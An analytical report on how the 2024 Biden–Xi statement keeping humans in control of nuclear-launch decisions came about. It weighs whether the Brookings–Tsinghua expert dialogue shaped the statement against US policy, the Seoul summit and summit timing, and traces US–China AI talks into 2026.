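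Sullivan said this was one reason the talks with China were difficult, since an agreement with Washington would open a visible gap between Beijing and Moscow. He also wrote that Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, so even a simple statement required long negotiation. His explanation of the delay is plausible, but it doesn't explain why China eventually agreed. In Lima, reporters asked him twice whether and how the Chinese position had changed. He first said he could not speak for Beijing, then said that the two sides had not had the agreement at Woodside and had it now, adding, "I'll leave it to you to fill in the gaps."

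### What remains undocumented

Many of the gaps are still there. The public record does not show:

- who first proposed the sentence to the other government, when, and in what words
- whether officials below Sullivan and Wang exchanged drafts, and who wrote the final version
- whether China's military took part, and when Xi gave his approval
- whether China asked for anything in return
- what the two sides said to each other about the text between Sullivan's departure from Beijing on 29 August and the Lima meeting

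The readouts match so closely that working-level exchanges very probably took place. The working group on nuclear command and control that ChinaTalk mentions would have been a natural place for them, but neither government has described the group's meetings. The presidents may not have discussed the sentence before Lima. Sullivan said in August that a call between them was being planned for the coming weeks, but the White House's Lima readout mentions only their call of 2 April, so the later call apparently never happened.

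Nearly everything known about the negotiation comes from Americans, and most of it from Sullivan, who has given two different estimates of how long it took. No Chinese official is known to have published an account of why Beijing agreed.

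## How strong are the experts' claims to have influenced the Lima statement?

American and Chinese experts agreed before their presidents did that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The evidence for that is fairly good, though it comes from the American team. There is much less evidence that the experts helped bring about the Lima statement, and almost none that they caused it. Most participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have been careful about what they claim. The boldest claims came from its funder and from a newspaper report of his speech.

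### What each speaker claimed

Most of the claims go back to the Brookings webinar of 10 January 2025, eight weeks after Lima. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said that one area of agreement that had "come to light" in the dialogue was the aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. He then said "we're proud to say" that Biden and Xi had "endorsed this principle". Since he expressed pride, he probably thought the dialogue had helped, but he did not say that anyone in either government got the principle from the experts.

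Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation had supported the dialogue since 2019, spoke next. After mentioning human control over nuclear weapons, he said that "it came from the publication of a common glossary", and that he was proud of the teams "for making this happen". The transcript is automated and this passage is garbled, so "it" may refer to progress in the dialogue more generally, but the natural reading is that he was crediting the glossary with leading to the presidents' agreement.

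Forrest's foundation was more careful in writing. Minderoo Foundation's *Genie in a bottle* calls the glossary a "significant milestone" and the Lima statement "another pivotal agreement". It mentions both while describing the dialogue's work, implying that the dialogue produced them, but does not explain how. The Geraldton Guardian's *Andrew Forrest speaks out on concerns for unconstrained AI use* made the strongest claim, reporting that the talks "resulted in" the agreement the presidents endorsed. The newspaper, from Forrest's home state of Western Australia, was covering his speech, so its report adds no independent support.

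Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, cautiously claimed that it had helped. The founders had hoped that norms agreed between Americans and Chinese would spread more widely, and he said there was now "some evidence" that this idea was credible. He did not say what the evidence was, but he probably had Lima in mind.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua claimed the least. She personally believed the dialogue had met its original objectives of communication, mutual understanding and trust among the experts. She also said tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". Neither she nor the other two Chinese panellists mentioned the Lima statement. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported the glossary as a key outcome of the dialogue. The panellists' silence is only weak evidence against the claim that the dialogue influenced the statement, because it would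 be risky for a Chinese scholar to say publicly that talks with Americans had changed Xi's position.

Another claim comes from a former senior US official who took part in the series of talks that met in Thailand. In May 2024 the former official told DefenseScoop that without Track II dialogues AI "probably wouldn't have been one of the seven things" the leaders agreed on at the Woodside summit. The subject was so complicated, the former official said, that people in both governments had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders. This is a strong claim about what would have happened otherwise, but the speaker had left government before joining the talks and was describing other people's decisions. Even if it is right, a further argument is needed to connect the summit's agreement to hold talks with the nuclear statement a year later.

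Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, identifies this former official in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* as a participant in a dialogue it funded. It also contributed $100,000 to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. It has an interest in believing that such talks work, but it concedes that "self promotion" makes some claims about them hard to evaluate.

No official who served in 2024 is known to have credited the experts with the Lima statement. According to the White House transcript of his briefing in Lima, Sullivan presented the statement as the work of the two governments and did not mention outside experts.

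People can easily credit an agreement to whichever earlier meeting they know about. *China, US launch AI dialogue*, a May 2026 newsletter article, states that the Geneva talks "produced" the nuclear agreement later in 2024. But Sullivan, who had good reason to speak well of a meeting his own staff had attended, wrote that Geneva "didn't produce any significant results".

| Claimant | Interest | Strength of the claim |
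|---|---|---|
| Kahl | Led the American team | The experts agreed first |
| Meserole | Helped to start the dialogue | The dialogue helped (hedged) |
| Xiao | Helped to run the Chinese side | None about Lima |
| Forrest | Funded the dialogue | The glossary caused the agreement |
| Minderoo Foundation | Funded the dialogue | The dialogue caused it (implied) |
| Geraldton Guardian | Reported Forrest's speech | The dialogue caused it |
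| Former official in the Thailand series | Took part in a different dialogue | Track II was probably necessary, but for Woodside |
| Sullivan | Negotiated the statement | Gives the experts no credit |

### Who agreed first?

Ryan Hass and Kahl reported the experts' common understanding in April 2024, seven months before the Lima statement. This rules out the possibility that the experts claimed to have agreed only after the presidents announced their own agreement.

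But a government can be influenced only on a question it has not already settled, and the United States committed itself to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022 (RSIS 2024). The experts' first public list of agreements, from December 2020, did not include the principle, and nothing published shows that they had agreed on it by 2022. According to the Brookings summary of a 2026 podcast, the dialogue has explored emerging issues before governments had fully developed their positions. That may be true of other subjects, but on this one Washington had a public position about two years before the experts announced theirs.

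The timing better supports a claim of influence on Beijing. In June 2024 a White House official reportedly said that China did not accept the human-control principle, and in November Xi affirmed it. The American team says the Chinese experts had already accepted it by April.

Influencing Beijing would also deserve the most credit. Sullivan conceded that the principle may sound like "low-hanging fruit" and described Beijing's agreement as the hard part. The experts therefore deserve little credit for thinking of the principle, but they would deserve a good deal if the Tsinghua team had persuaded its government to accept it. The Chinese participants are best placed to know whether that happened, and none of them has said that it did.

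### Kahl's two jobs

Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy from 2021 to 2023, so he was the Pentagon's senior policy official when the United States made its 2022 commitment. He then took over the American side of the dialogue. His time in office gave him unusually good access to the government, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the idea moved from the dialogue to the government or the other way around.

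He may have carried the American position from the government to the experts. Anyone in his position would have known the policy and could have defended it without instructions. The Chinese participants could sensibly have treated his views as a guide to official thinking. If so, the "common understanding" amounted to Chinese experts accepting a position the US government already held.

Somebody in Washington may also have asked the team to test the idea. A person interviewed by Founders Pledge described "trial balloons" in such dialogues, where officials suggest that participants float a proposal, then decide from the reaction whether to raise it officially. There is no evidence that the Biden administration did this with the nuclear principle, but events would have looked much the same to an observer if it had.

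Kahl could also have carried information back. If he told former colleagues that a Chinese team with government connections accepted the principle, he would have given them a reason to keep pressing Beijing. This is probably the most plausible way the dialogue could have helped on the American side, because the experts need only have reported something useful about what China might accept, not invented anything. But nobody has published a record of such a conversation, and Chhabra's remark in June suggests that the Chinese government was still refusing, whatever the Chinese experts accepted.

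### Did the experts reach the people who decided?

Both governments very probably knew what the Brookings–Tsinghua experts were saying, given the official observers and summary reports that Xiao and Zhu described. Organisers of other dialogues told Founders Pledge that participants usually brief their governments afterwards, and that each side expects the other to do so. The former official in the Thailand series described this as debriefing old colleagues "over a beer".

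These accounts show that information could reach the governments, but not that this point reached the people negotiating the statement. Xiao and Zhu did not name the departments or give the dates of the reports. Even a report that reached the right office may have contained little about nuclear weapons, since the version Tsinghua CISS published in April 2024 left the subject out.

One set of briefings is better documented, but it was for Trump administration officials and came too late to have influenced what Biden did in 2024. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), a $50,000 grant paid for Brookings and the Hoover Institution to hold these briefings, along with roundtables. The report says the grant "expanded and diversified" the policymakers who could benefit from the dialogue, which suggests that some officials had already been hearing from its participants.

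China's political system might have made influence easier than one would expect. Founders Pledge cites Matthew Evangelista's argument that Soviet leaders were so powerful that an outside idea could overcome strong opposition if the general secretary supported it. China is also highly centralised, so the experts might have needed to persuade only a few people. But Founders Pledge warns against applying Soviet lessons too readily, and the argument shows only that influence was possible. If only a few people were involved, few could confirm whether the experts influenced the statement.

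### The glossary

Forrest's claim about the glossary is the easiest to test, because it concerns a specific document. The teams published their two glossaries on 30 August 2024, the day after Sullivan left Beijing. By either of his estimates, the negotiations had already been under way for at least eight months, so publishing the glossaries could not have started them, though it could have helped in the last eleven weeks. China's refusal to sign the Seoul document in September suggests that publication had no large immediate effect.

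The teams had been working on the terms for much longer, so a more generous version of Forrest's claim would credit the preparation instead of the publication. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) reports that experts discussed 25 overlapping entries on 19 September 2023 and planned to release a joint glossary. They eventually published two parallel glossaries whose definitions sometimes differed considerably, so Forrest's phrase "common glossary" overstates how much the two had in common.

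The contents do not help his case much either. The entries published in August 2024 cover weapons, unmanned vehicles, machine learning, command and control, and the relationship between people and machines, but none is about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "nuclear" appears once in the definitions from Brookings, in a list of materials that ammunition can contain.

Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints both governments' summaries, so readers can check them for three phrases from the glossaries.

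- **"Human control"** appears in the Lima statement, and "meaningful human control" is an entry in both glossaries. But "human control" was already common in government documents.
- **"Decision"** is a poor match. The Americans defined a "decision point" as a moment when a commander expects to make a key decision about a course of action. The Tsinghua CISS entry describes a commander who has received an order from a superior. A president deciding on nuclear war has no superior.
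- **"Prudent and responsible"**, in the American readout's sentence on military AI, is more distinctive, but China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI in October 2023. The phrase therefore probably came from Beijing's own vocabulary, ten months before the glossaries appeared.

The glossary might also have influenced the statement by showing negotiators who had read its drafts that the word "meaningful" would cause trouble. The two teams disagreed about what makes human control "meaningful", and the Lima statement leaves that word out. Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese terms, told the webinar that the purpose was both to agree on definitions and to understand why the two sides' definitions differed.

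However, they could have seen this without the experts' help. "Meaningful human control" was a scholars' term, and the American team had taken even its definition from a paper by two scholars. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither government had much reason to propose "meaningful human control", so the Lima text would probably have left it out even without the glossary.

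### The experts' sentence and the presidents' sentence

The wording that Hass and Kahl published with Brookings in April is closer to the Lima statement than anything in the glossaries. They wrote that humans must "maintain control over" the "final decision to use nuclear weapons" and be responsible for it. In Lima, the presidents agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their sentence lacks the word "final" and the point about responsibility, but is otherwise very similar.

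A negotiator could have borrowed the phrase, but English has few short ways to express this idea, and Kahl had come from a government already committed to it. The resemblance would be stronger evidence of influence if the presidents had kept something unusual, such as the requirement that humans be "responsible" for the decision. The missing words are not strong evidence against the claim, since negotiators often shorten a text to get it accepted. As in the earlier example about matching wording, a match on such an obvious principle should raise confidence in the claim only slightly.

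The governments' summaries do not credit the experts. In the Chinese summary, the presidents speak positively of strategic communication (Beijing's usual term for the Sullivan–Wang meetings) and of regular contact between their diplomatic and security teams. A summit summary would seldom thank a think tank, so the omission is weak evidence about the experts' influence, but the text does show which channels the two governments wanted to praise.

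### What good testimony looks like

Officials sometimes give outsiders credit. In the negotiations that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union needed a way to tell secret nuclear tests from earthquakes, and Soviet participants at the Pugwash conferences disliked the American proposal to send inspectors. According to Founders Pledge, conference participants proposed sealed "black box" earthquake detectors instead. Jerome Wiesner, President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. The governments never used the boxes, but the idea helped move the deadlocked discussions forward.

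This case is much stronger than the one for Lima. The proposal was unusual enough to trace, it addressed a specific problem, and senior officials said where it came from. Seaborg is probably a better witness than Wiesner, who had taken part in unofficial talks himself. There is no comparable evidence for the Lima statement. Sullivan has discussed the negotiation several times without connecting the experts with the result, though he has an interest in protecting his own share of the credit. Accounts from officials on either side who worked on the text under him and Wang would help.

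### Deniable work and missing evidence

The participants can reasonably reply that a dialogue of this kind works because it is private, so it should leave few traces. Meserole told the webinar that keeping the early rounds private had helped build trust. A Chinese official who found the experts' work useful would be unlikely to cite it in a published document, and an American official might avoid citing it to protect the Chinese participants.

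In the 2026 Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, who took part on the American side, gave a modest account of what such work can achieve. He said the experts explore "not policies, but ideas", which governments are free to ignore. This would fit the Lima statement well, since the experts could have made an idea a little more familiar in Beijing without ever knowing whether it mattered. But his account would also fit if both governments had ignored the experts and arrived at the principle on their own.

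In that conversation, Hass asked what Edelman would say to people who are cynical about Track II, but neither of them mentioned Lima. If they believed that the dialogue had led to the presidents' statement, that would have been the obvious answer. They may have been discreet, or thinking about the next official talks, but their silence makes it a little less likely that they believed it.

Confidentiality can explain why there is no evidence that the experts influenced the statement, but it is not itself evidence that they did. Suppose someone is initially 30% confident that they did, and the work was so secret that even then there was a 95% chance of no document surfacing by now. If the experts had no influence, there would be no such document to find, so the chance is 100%. Finding nothing then lowers the person's confidence to about 29%, which is 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.7). With enough secrecy,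 confidence barely falls, but it can never rise, because finding nothing is always at least as likely if the experts had no influence.

The appeal to secrecy is also stronger for China than for the United States. The American participants have already described the dialogue in articles, a webinar and a podcast, and have disclosed the nuclear understanding. They could probably say, without exposing any Chinese colleague, what year the teams reached it and whether they told anyone at the White House before Lima. Those two facts would show whether the claim that the dialogue helped deserves much more weight, though they would not prove that the experts influenced Beijing.

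## What else could explain the Lima statement?

The United States committed itself to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022 and began asking other countries to do the same in 2023. China gave up little by accepting the principle. These two facts explain most of the Lima statement's content. They do not explain its date, because both were already true in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside and made no such statement. A year of official talks that had to finish before Biden left office better explains the date. Experts may have made those talks easier, but they deserve little credit for the content.

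### American policy and pressure

American officials heard the idea of human control over nuclear weapons from their own advisers. In January 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The commission also recommended that the United States hold separate discussions with China and Russia about AI's effect on stability in a crisis. At that time, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had not announced any agreement on nuclear decisions.

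Governments began committing to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022. In June, Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI, and encouraged other nuclear powers to do the same. In July, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) committed themselves in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In October, the U.S. Department of Defense made nearly the same promise in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), and complained that the United States had made "little progress" with China on strategic dialogue "despite consistent U.S. efforts".

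The 2022 promise includes the word "informing", which extends it to warning and advice. The Lima statement leaves these out. Under the 2022 wording, a government that let software alone judge whether an attack was under way would arguably be breaking its promise, even if the president gave the order to fire.

Washington then asked others to follow. It put the principle into its February 2023 declaration on military AI, and Sullivan called for a global accord that June. On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, a journalist asked Paul Dean, a senior arms control official, about human decisions in responding to cyberattacks. Dean brought up nuclear weapons himself, saying that only a human being would ever decide to use them and that "we would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024). The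 Japan Times (2024) reported this as a senior official urging the two countries to match the Western pledge.

Dean said such a statement would be especially welcome from the five recognised nuclear powers together, but the Lima statement came from only two. Another journalist at the briefing asked him whether talks with China offered any prospect of controlling AI in nuclear command. He gave no hint of a negotiation, although by Sullivan's estimates one had been going on for months. He may have stayed quiet to protect it, or he may not have known about it.

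The last American step before Lima was the national security memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that the memorandum explicitly prohibited using AI to get around existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. It came 23 days before the Lima meeting, too late to have started the process that led to the statement, and it added little to a two-year-old policy. At most it reassured Beijing that the Americans would hold themselves to the same rule.

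American policy explains the statement's content well, since the phrase "maintain human control" appears in both the 2022 paper and the Lima text. The policy does much less to explain China's change of position, because China had been refusing Washington's requests for well over a year.

Pressure may even have delayed agreement. After Woodside, a Lawfare article pointed out that the United States had already committed itself to human control, so it had nothing new to offer China in exchange. The article also raised the possibility of "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. If Chinese officials reacted this way, each public American request would have made the principle look more like an American interest.

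### The cost to China

Beijing gave up little by making the promise. China's stated policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has promoted that policy in papers submitted to meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that plans to fire only in reply to an attack has less use for a machine that can fire within seconds. Authority over China's nuclear weapons also rests with the Party leadership and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and leaders who keep that authority to themselves are unlikely to want to hand it to software.

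China had already joined declarations that committed it to just as little. In January 2022 the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers, including Xi, jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In 2023 China endorsed a modest, non-binding "call to action" on military AI at a summit in The Hague, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had called for AI to remain under human control, so applying the idea to nuclear weapons did not require a new doctrine.

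The vague terms also made the statement easier for China to accept. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that each country has its own understanding of "human control", so China could affirm the principle without accepting an American interpretation of it.

The promise also did not restrict the technology for tracking China's mobile missiles, so China gained little protection, although it gave up little too. Su and colleagues quote a 2018 paper from the Tsinghua centre that raised the worry about such tracking before the dialogue with Brookings began.

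A serious objection to all this is that China may be moving towards a posture in which speed matters a great deal. The US government has said that China may be preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could already do so, reacting "within a few minutes". Su and colleagues add that China is thought to be building an increasingly capable network of early-warning radars and satellites, though nobody has directly linked AI to it.

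A force with only minutes to react has good reason to automate its warning system. The 2022 Western wording might have restricted such automation, but the Lima wording does not, which may be why China could accept only the Lima wording.

The two countries gave up little by making the promise, but that can't explain its timing. They would have given up just as little at Woodside, or in June 2024, when Tarun Chhabra reportedly said that China did not accept the promise. By his account, he was describing the narrow principle that machines should stay out of the decision to launch, so China's reluctance cannot have been only about the broader wording.

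### The Seoul summit

On 10 September 2024, governments at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in Seoul, adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". According to Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 63 countries eventually endorsed it. China, India and Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

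The last 19 words of the Blueprint's nuclear clause, from "maintain" to "employment", are identical to the promise that the United States, Britain and France made in a 2022 paper. No drafting record is public, but whoever wrote the clause almost certainly took the wording from that paper. China was therefore asked to sign a sentence written by three rival nuclear powers, in a forum it did not control.

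China's refusal attracted some bad publicity. AFP's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), made it sound as if Beijing wanted to keep the option of letting AI control its weapons. The Lima statement countered that impression 67 days later. The timing is consistent with the idea that embarrassment at Seoul pushed China towards agreement.

However, the pressure was probably weak. China was one of about 30 countries at the summit that did not endorse the document, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. Many governments also had mixed feelings about the clause itself. Palayer and Bruun report that Washington had dropped similar language from its own declaration in 2023, partly because some states thought it would legitimise nuclear weapons. Countries that object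 to nuclear weapons altogether were unlikely to press China hard to commit to human control over their use.

It is also unclear what China was refusing. The nuclear clause was one part of the Blueprint, which had 20 recommended actions. China's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, gave no reason and pointed to Xi's own AI initiative instead, according to the American radio station WZDM. In December the UN General Assembly adopted a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI that was similar in spirit to the Blueprint but, as Palayer and Bruun note, did not mention weapons of mass destruction. China was not among the seven countries that opposed it or abstained. This suggests that Beijing objected to either the nuclear clause or the forum, and not to common language on military AI in general.

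A government can hold a principle and still refuse to sign a document on the subject, so one should not read too much into a refusal. In February 2026 the United States also declined to endorse the outcome of the next summit in the series (RSIS, 2026), but three months later it reaffirmed that it would keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

Comparing the wording of the proposals shows how the principle narrowed and widened before Lima.

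| Date | Who | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | US advisory commission | Authorising nuclear use |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| April 2024 | Brookings and Tsinghua teams, as the Americans reported | The "final decision" to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2024 | Dean | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
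| September 2024 | Seoul Blueprint | The same as in July 2022 |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The table shows that the American advisory commission had used a narrow version in 2021, and that Dean used one in public in May 2024. An American negotiator who needed something more modest than the 2022 text could therefore have found one inside the government. This weakens one argument for the experts' influence, which is that the presidents also left out warning and advice, perhaps because the dialogue had shown negotiators which version China could accept. The general subject was not unusual either. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, found that existing initiatives on AI and nuclear weapons had focused mainly on human control over decisions.

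### The last meeting

Biden had good reasons to want a result in Lima. He had ended his re-election campaign on 21 July, so Beijing knew from then on that he would soon leave office. The Geneva talks had produced no result he could cite, and a second round had not taken place. Nover called the statement a "big victory" for Biden in what was likely his last meeting with Xi as president. NHPR noted that China had made the statement for the first time just as Biden was preparing to leave.

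The statement carried almost no political risk for Biden at home. It was not a treaty, so he didn't need Senate approval, and it added no commitments for the American military beyond those in the 2022 policy. Congress took a similar position in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law the following month and made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

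Xi's reasons are much harder to establish. He may have wanted to show Donald Trump's incoming administration that China could make agreements on sensitive subjects. Or he may have preferred to reach an agreement with Joe Biden, whom he knew, before dealing with the less predictable Trump. Both motives are plausible, but no Chinese official is known to have confirmed either, and no published evidence of Xi's thinking supports them.

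If Xi was preparing for Trump, Trump's victory could have affected Xi's final approval, but it came only days before the Lima meeting, too late to have started the negotiation. Biden's departure is a better explanation, because both sides had known about it for almost four months.

Summit politics explains why officials would want to finish a text by mid-November, if they already had one, but it does little to explain the statement's content. A president who wants something to announce has many options, and the White House presented other results from the same meeting.

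### Why not earlier?

China is known or reported to have held back three times before Lima: at Woodside, in June 2024 (by Chhabra's account), and at Seoul. How to interpret the timing of the Lima statement depends on whether China was really refusing on those occasions or just waiting.

If Chhabra described China's position accurately, China changed it in the 145 days between his remark on 24 June and the Lima meeting. That period included Biden's withdrawal from the election, Sullivan's visit to Beijing, the publication of the experts' glossaries, the Seoul summit, the October memorandum and Trump's victory. Sullivan's visit is the most likely to have mattered, because it was the only one of these events that put an American negotiator in front of the people who had to approve the sentence. The experts' April understanding predates the period, though Chinese officials could have taken notice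 of it later.

The other possibility is that China was never as opposed to the principle as it appeared. Negotiators often withhold agreement until they can gain more from it. If Beijing had joined the Seoul Blueprint, it would have given the Americans what they wanted and been only one of more than 60 countries on the list. By waiting until Lima, it could present the principle as an agreement between two equal powers, in words that France and Britain had not written.

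The timing of the presidents' meetings supports this reading. Biden and Xi did not meet in person between Woodside and Lima, so if both governments wanted them to announce the principle face to face, they had only two opportunities, a year apart. The question is then mostly why they did not announce it at Woodside, and there is a fairly good answer. According to the article in Lawfare, the two countries seemed to have held few direct conversations about military AI by then, and trust between them was so low that an agreement would take much more talking.

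Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, credit the Lima agreement to the official dialogue on AI and call it the most significant advance from those talks. This is a fair description of the channel between Sullivan and Wang, but it gives too much credit to the Geneva meeting, where human control of nuclear weapons hardly came up.

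### Comparing the explanations

Each explanation implies something about when China should have agreed, in what words, and how its position should have moved.

| Explanation | Timing it predicts | Wording it predicts | Change in China's position it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American policy and pressure | Agreement some time after the requests began in 2023 | Close to the 2022 promise | Gradual yielding | "Maintain human control" matches, but the words on informing decisions are missing; China held out for well over a year |
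| Low cost to China | Agreement soon after the first request | Narrow and vague | Little or none | The wording fits very well; the reported refusal in June does not |
| Multilateral pressure | Agreement at Seoul or soon afterwards | The Seoul clause | Yielding to a group | China refused at Seoul and agreed 67 days later, with one country, to a narrower text |
| Summit politics | A leaders' meeting late in Biden's term | Short and non-binding; otherwise no prediction | A late decision by Xi | The timing fits very well, but negotiations had begun about a year earlier |
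| Expert influence | Some time after the experts agreed, by April 2024 at the latest | Close to the experts' sentence | Chinese experts first, their government later | The order fits; "final" and the point about responsibility are missing; China reportedly still refused in June |

Multilateral pressure is the weakest explanation because its clearest prediction, that China would sign at Seoul, was wrong. Summit politics best explains the statement's timing, and the idea that it demanded little of either country best explains its wording, but each explanation is weak on the other point.

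The order of events and the wording fit expert influence, but they would also fit if the experts had merely discussed a principle that officials were already pursuing. Only China's change of position could have distinguished the two explanations, and there is no public proof that the Tsinghua team persuaded its government.

### More than one cause

Historians call an event overdetermined when it had several causes, each sufficient on its own. The usual test of a cause, asking what would have happened without it, can mislead in such cases. If American pressure alone would have persuaded China, and the approaching end of Biden's term alone would have done so too, then China would still have agreed if only one had been absent, and by this test, neither mattered.

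The Lima statement probably didn't have several causes that were each sufficient, because most of the proposed causes had already failed to produce a statement by themselves. American requests did not persuade China in 2023. The two presidents' meeting at Woodside didn't produce a statement either, even though China would have given up little by agreeing. The causes seem to have worked together. American policy provided the principle, narrow wording removed most of what China would have had to give up, the talks between Sullivan and Wang produced a text, and the Lima meeting set the deadline.

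Expert dialogue could have contributed to such a combination without deciding the content. The strongest argument for this is reactive devaluation. If Chinese officials distrusted the principle because it was American, hearing it from a respected Chinese team would have helped, because they could treat it as partly their own. The argument would be more convincing if the Tsinghua team had published the nuclear understanding, or if the American team's leader had not recently been a Pentagon official.

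A contribution of this kind would be hard to detect even with good records. Suppose, for illustration, that officials working alone had a 40% chance of agreeing on a text by Lima, and that the experts raised this to 50%. If the experts never made agreement less likely, then, given that the two governments did agree, the chance that they would have failed without the experts is (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20%. The experts would have helped, but there would still be an 80% chance that the presidents would have made the statement without them.

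Even if unofficial dialogue only sped up the negotiations, it could have determined whether Biden and Xi made a statement at all, because Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025. If it shortened the negotiations by three months, then without it the text would not have been ready until mid-February, when Trump was president and had no obligation to support it.

Even then, it would be hard to say which experts deserved the credit. *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon*, a press report on the Lima meeting, mentions that semi-official exchanges on nuclear arms had resumed while the formal talks were stalled. Su and colleagues cite an online roundtable on AI and nuclear weapons for experts from the five recognised nuclear powers, held on 24 June 2024, the same day as Chhabra's remark. A Chinese official who became more comfortable with the principle that year could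 have heard it from any of these groups, or from Sullivan.

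## What followed from the Geneva talks and the Lima statement?

After Lima, both governments continued to endorse human control over AI, but neither is known to have turned the Lima statement into a new rule, an agreed definition or a way of checking compliance. The Biden administration held no second round of AI talks. Officials returned to the subject in September 2026, under President Trump, during trade negotiations. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions. That would cover far more than the Lima statement, but China's summary of the meeting doesn't mention such an agreement.

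### The gap after Lima

Biden had 65 days left in office after the Lima meeting. The second round of AI talks that Chinese officials had announced in August 2024 had not taken place when Trump became president on 20 January 2025. CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, gives a short history of the official dialogue that runs from Woodside to Geneva and Lima, then skips 18 months to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The programme treats the dialogue as a success, so it would probably have mentioned another round if there had been one.

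Neither government had much reason to hurry. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), the Geneva talks produced little except complaints, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

### From a statement to a practice

Either government could put the Lima principle into practice by writing it into law or into the orders that govern its nuclear forces. The two could also agree on what "human control" requires, or let each other check compliance.

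The United States has done the most, but mainly by continuing its 2022 policy. The defence act of December 2024 put a similar principle into law, but Congress had been working on the act for months before Lima. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026, though it might well have done so without the Lima statement.

As far as is known, China has published no doctrine or law that applies the Lima sentence to its own forces. It keeps most of its nuclear procedures secret, so internal orders may exist. Some evidence suggests that Beijing still stands by the statement. In its history, CCTV told a domestic audience about both the nuclear sentence and the commitment on military AI, which Xinhua's Chinese-language report had left out in 2024.

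The governments have not published a shared definition of human control. The closest substitutes are the experts' glossaries, which are unofficial and define the term differently. Neither government has announced inspections or exchanges of information about AI in its nuclear systems.

The statement did not require either country to change anything, so none of this means that either broke its word, and compliance is poor evidence that the statement had any effect. Better evidence would be a change that a government made because of the statement, such as cancelling an automated system or revising a launch procedure, but no such case is public.

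### Trade officials restart the talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to hold talks between their governments, according to CCTV News. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, an American non-profit, told CCTV News that the two sides had also reached an understanding in principle that month on a channel for AI incidents.

The first known official session since Geneva came four months later. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI during consultations on economic and trade issues. Bessent led the American side, and his counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic and trade negotiations with Washington. After they met on 20 September, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal AI dialogue and an emergency line for safety incidents. According to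 Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks. He named runaway agents (AI programs that act on their own and escape control) and non-state groups, including those operating in cyberspace.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the governments announced the results at the end. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House said the two countries had "established" a dialogue on risks and benefits and would hold the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese State Council said they had agreed to establish one and would hold the next exchange "in" November. Both promised a communication channel for incidents. Both also called the November exchange the "next" one, so they had probably counted the conversation alongside the trade talks as the first.

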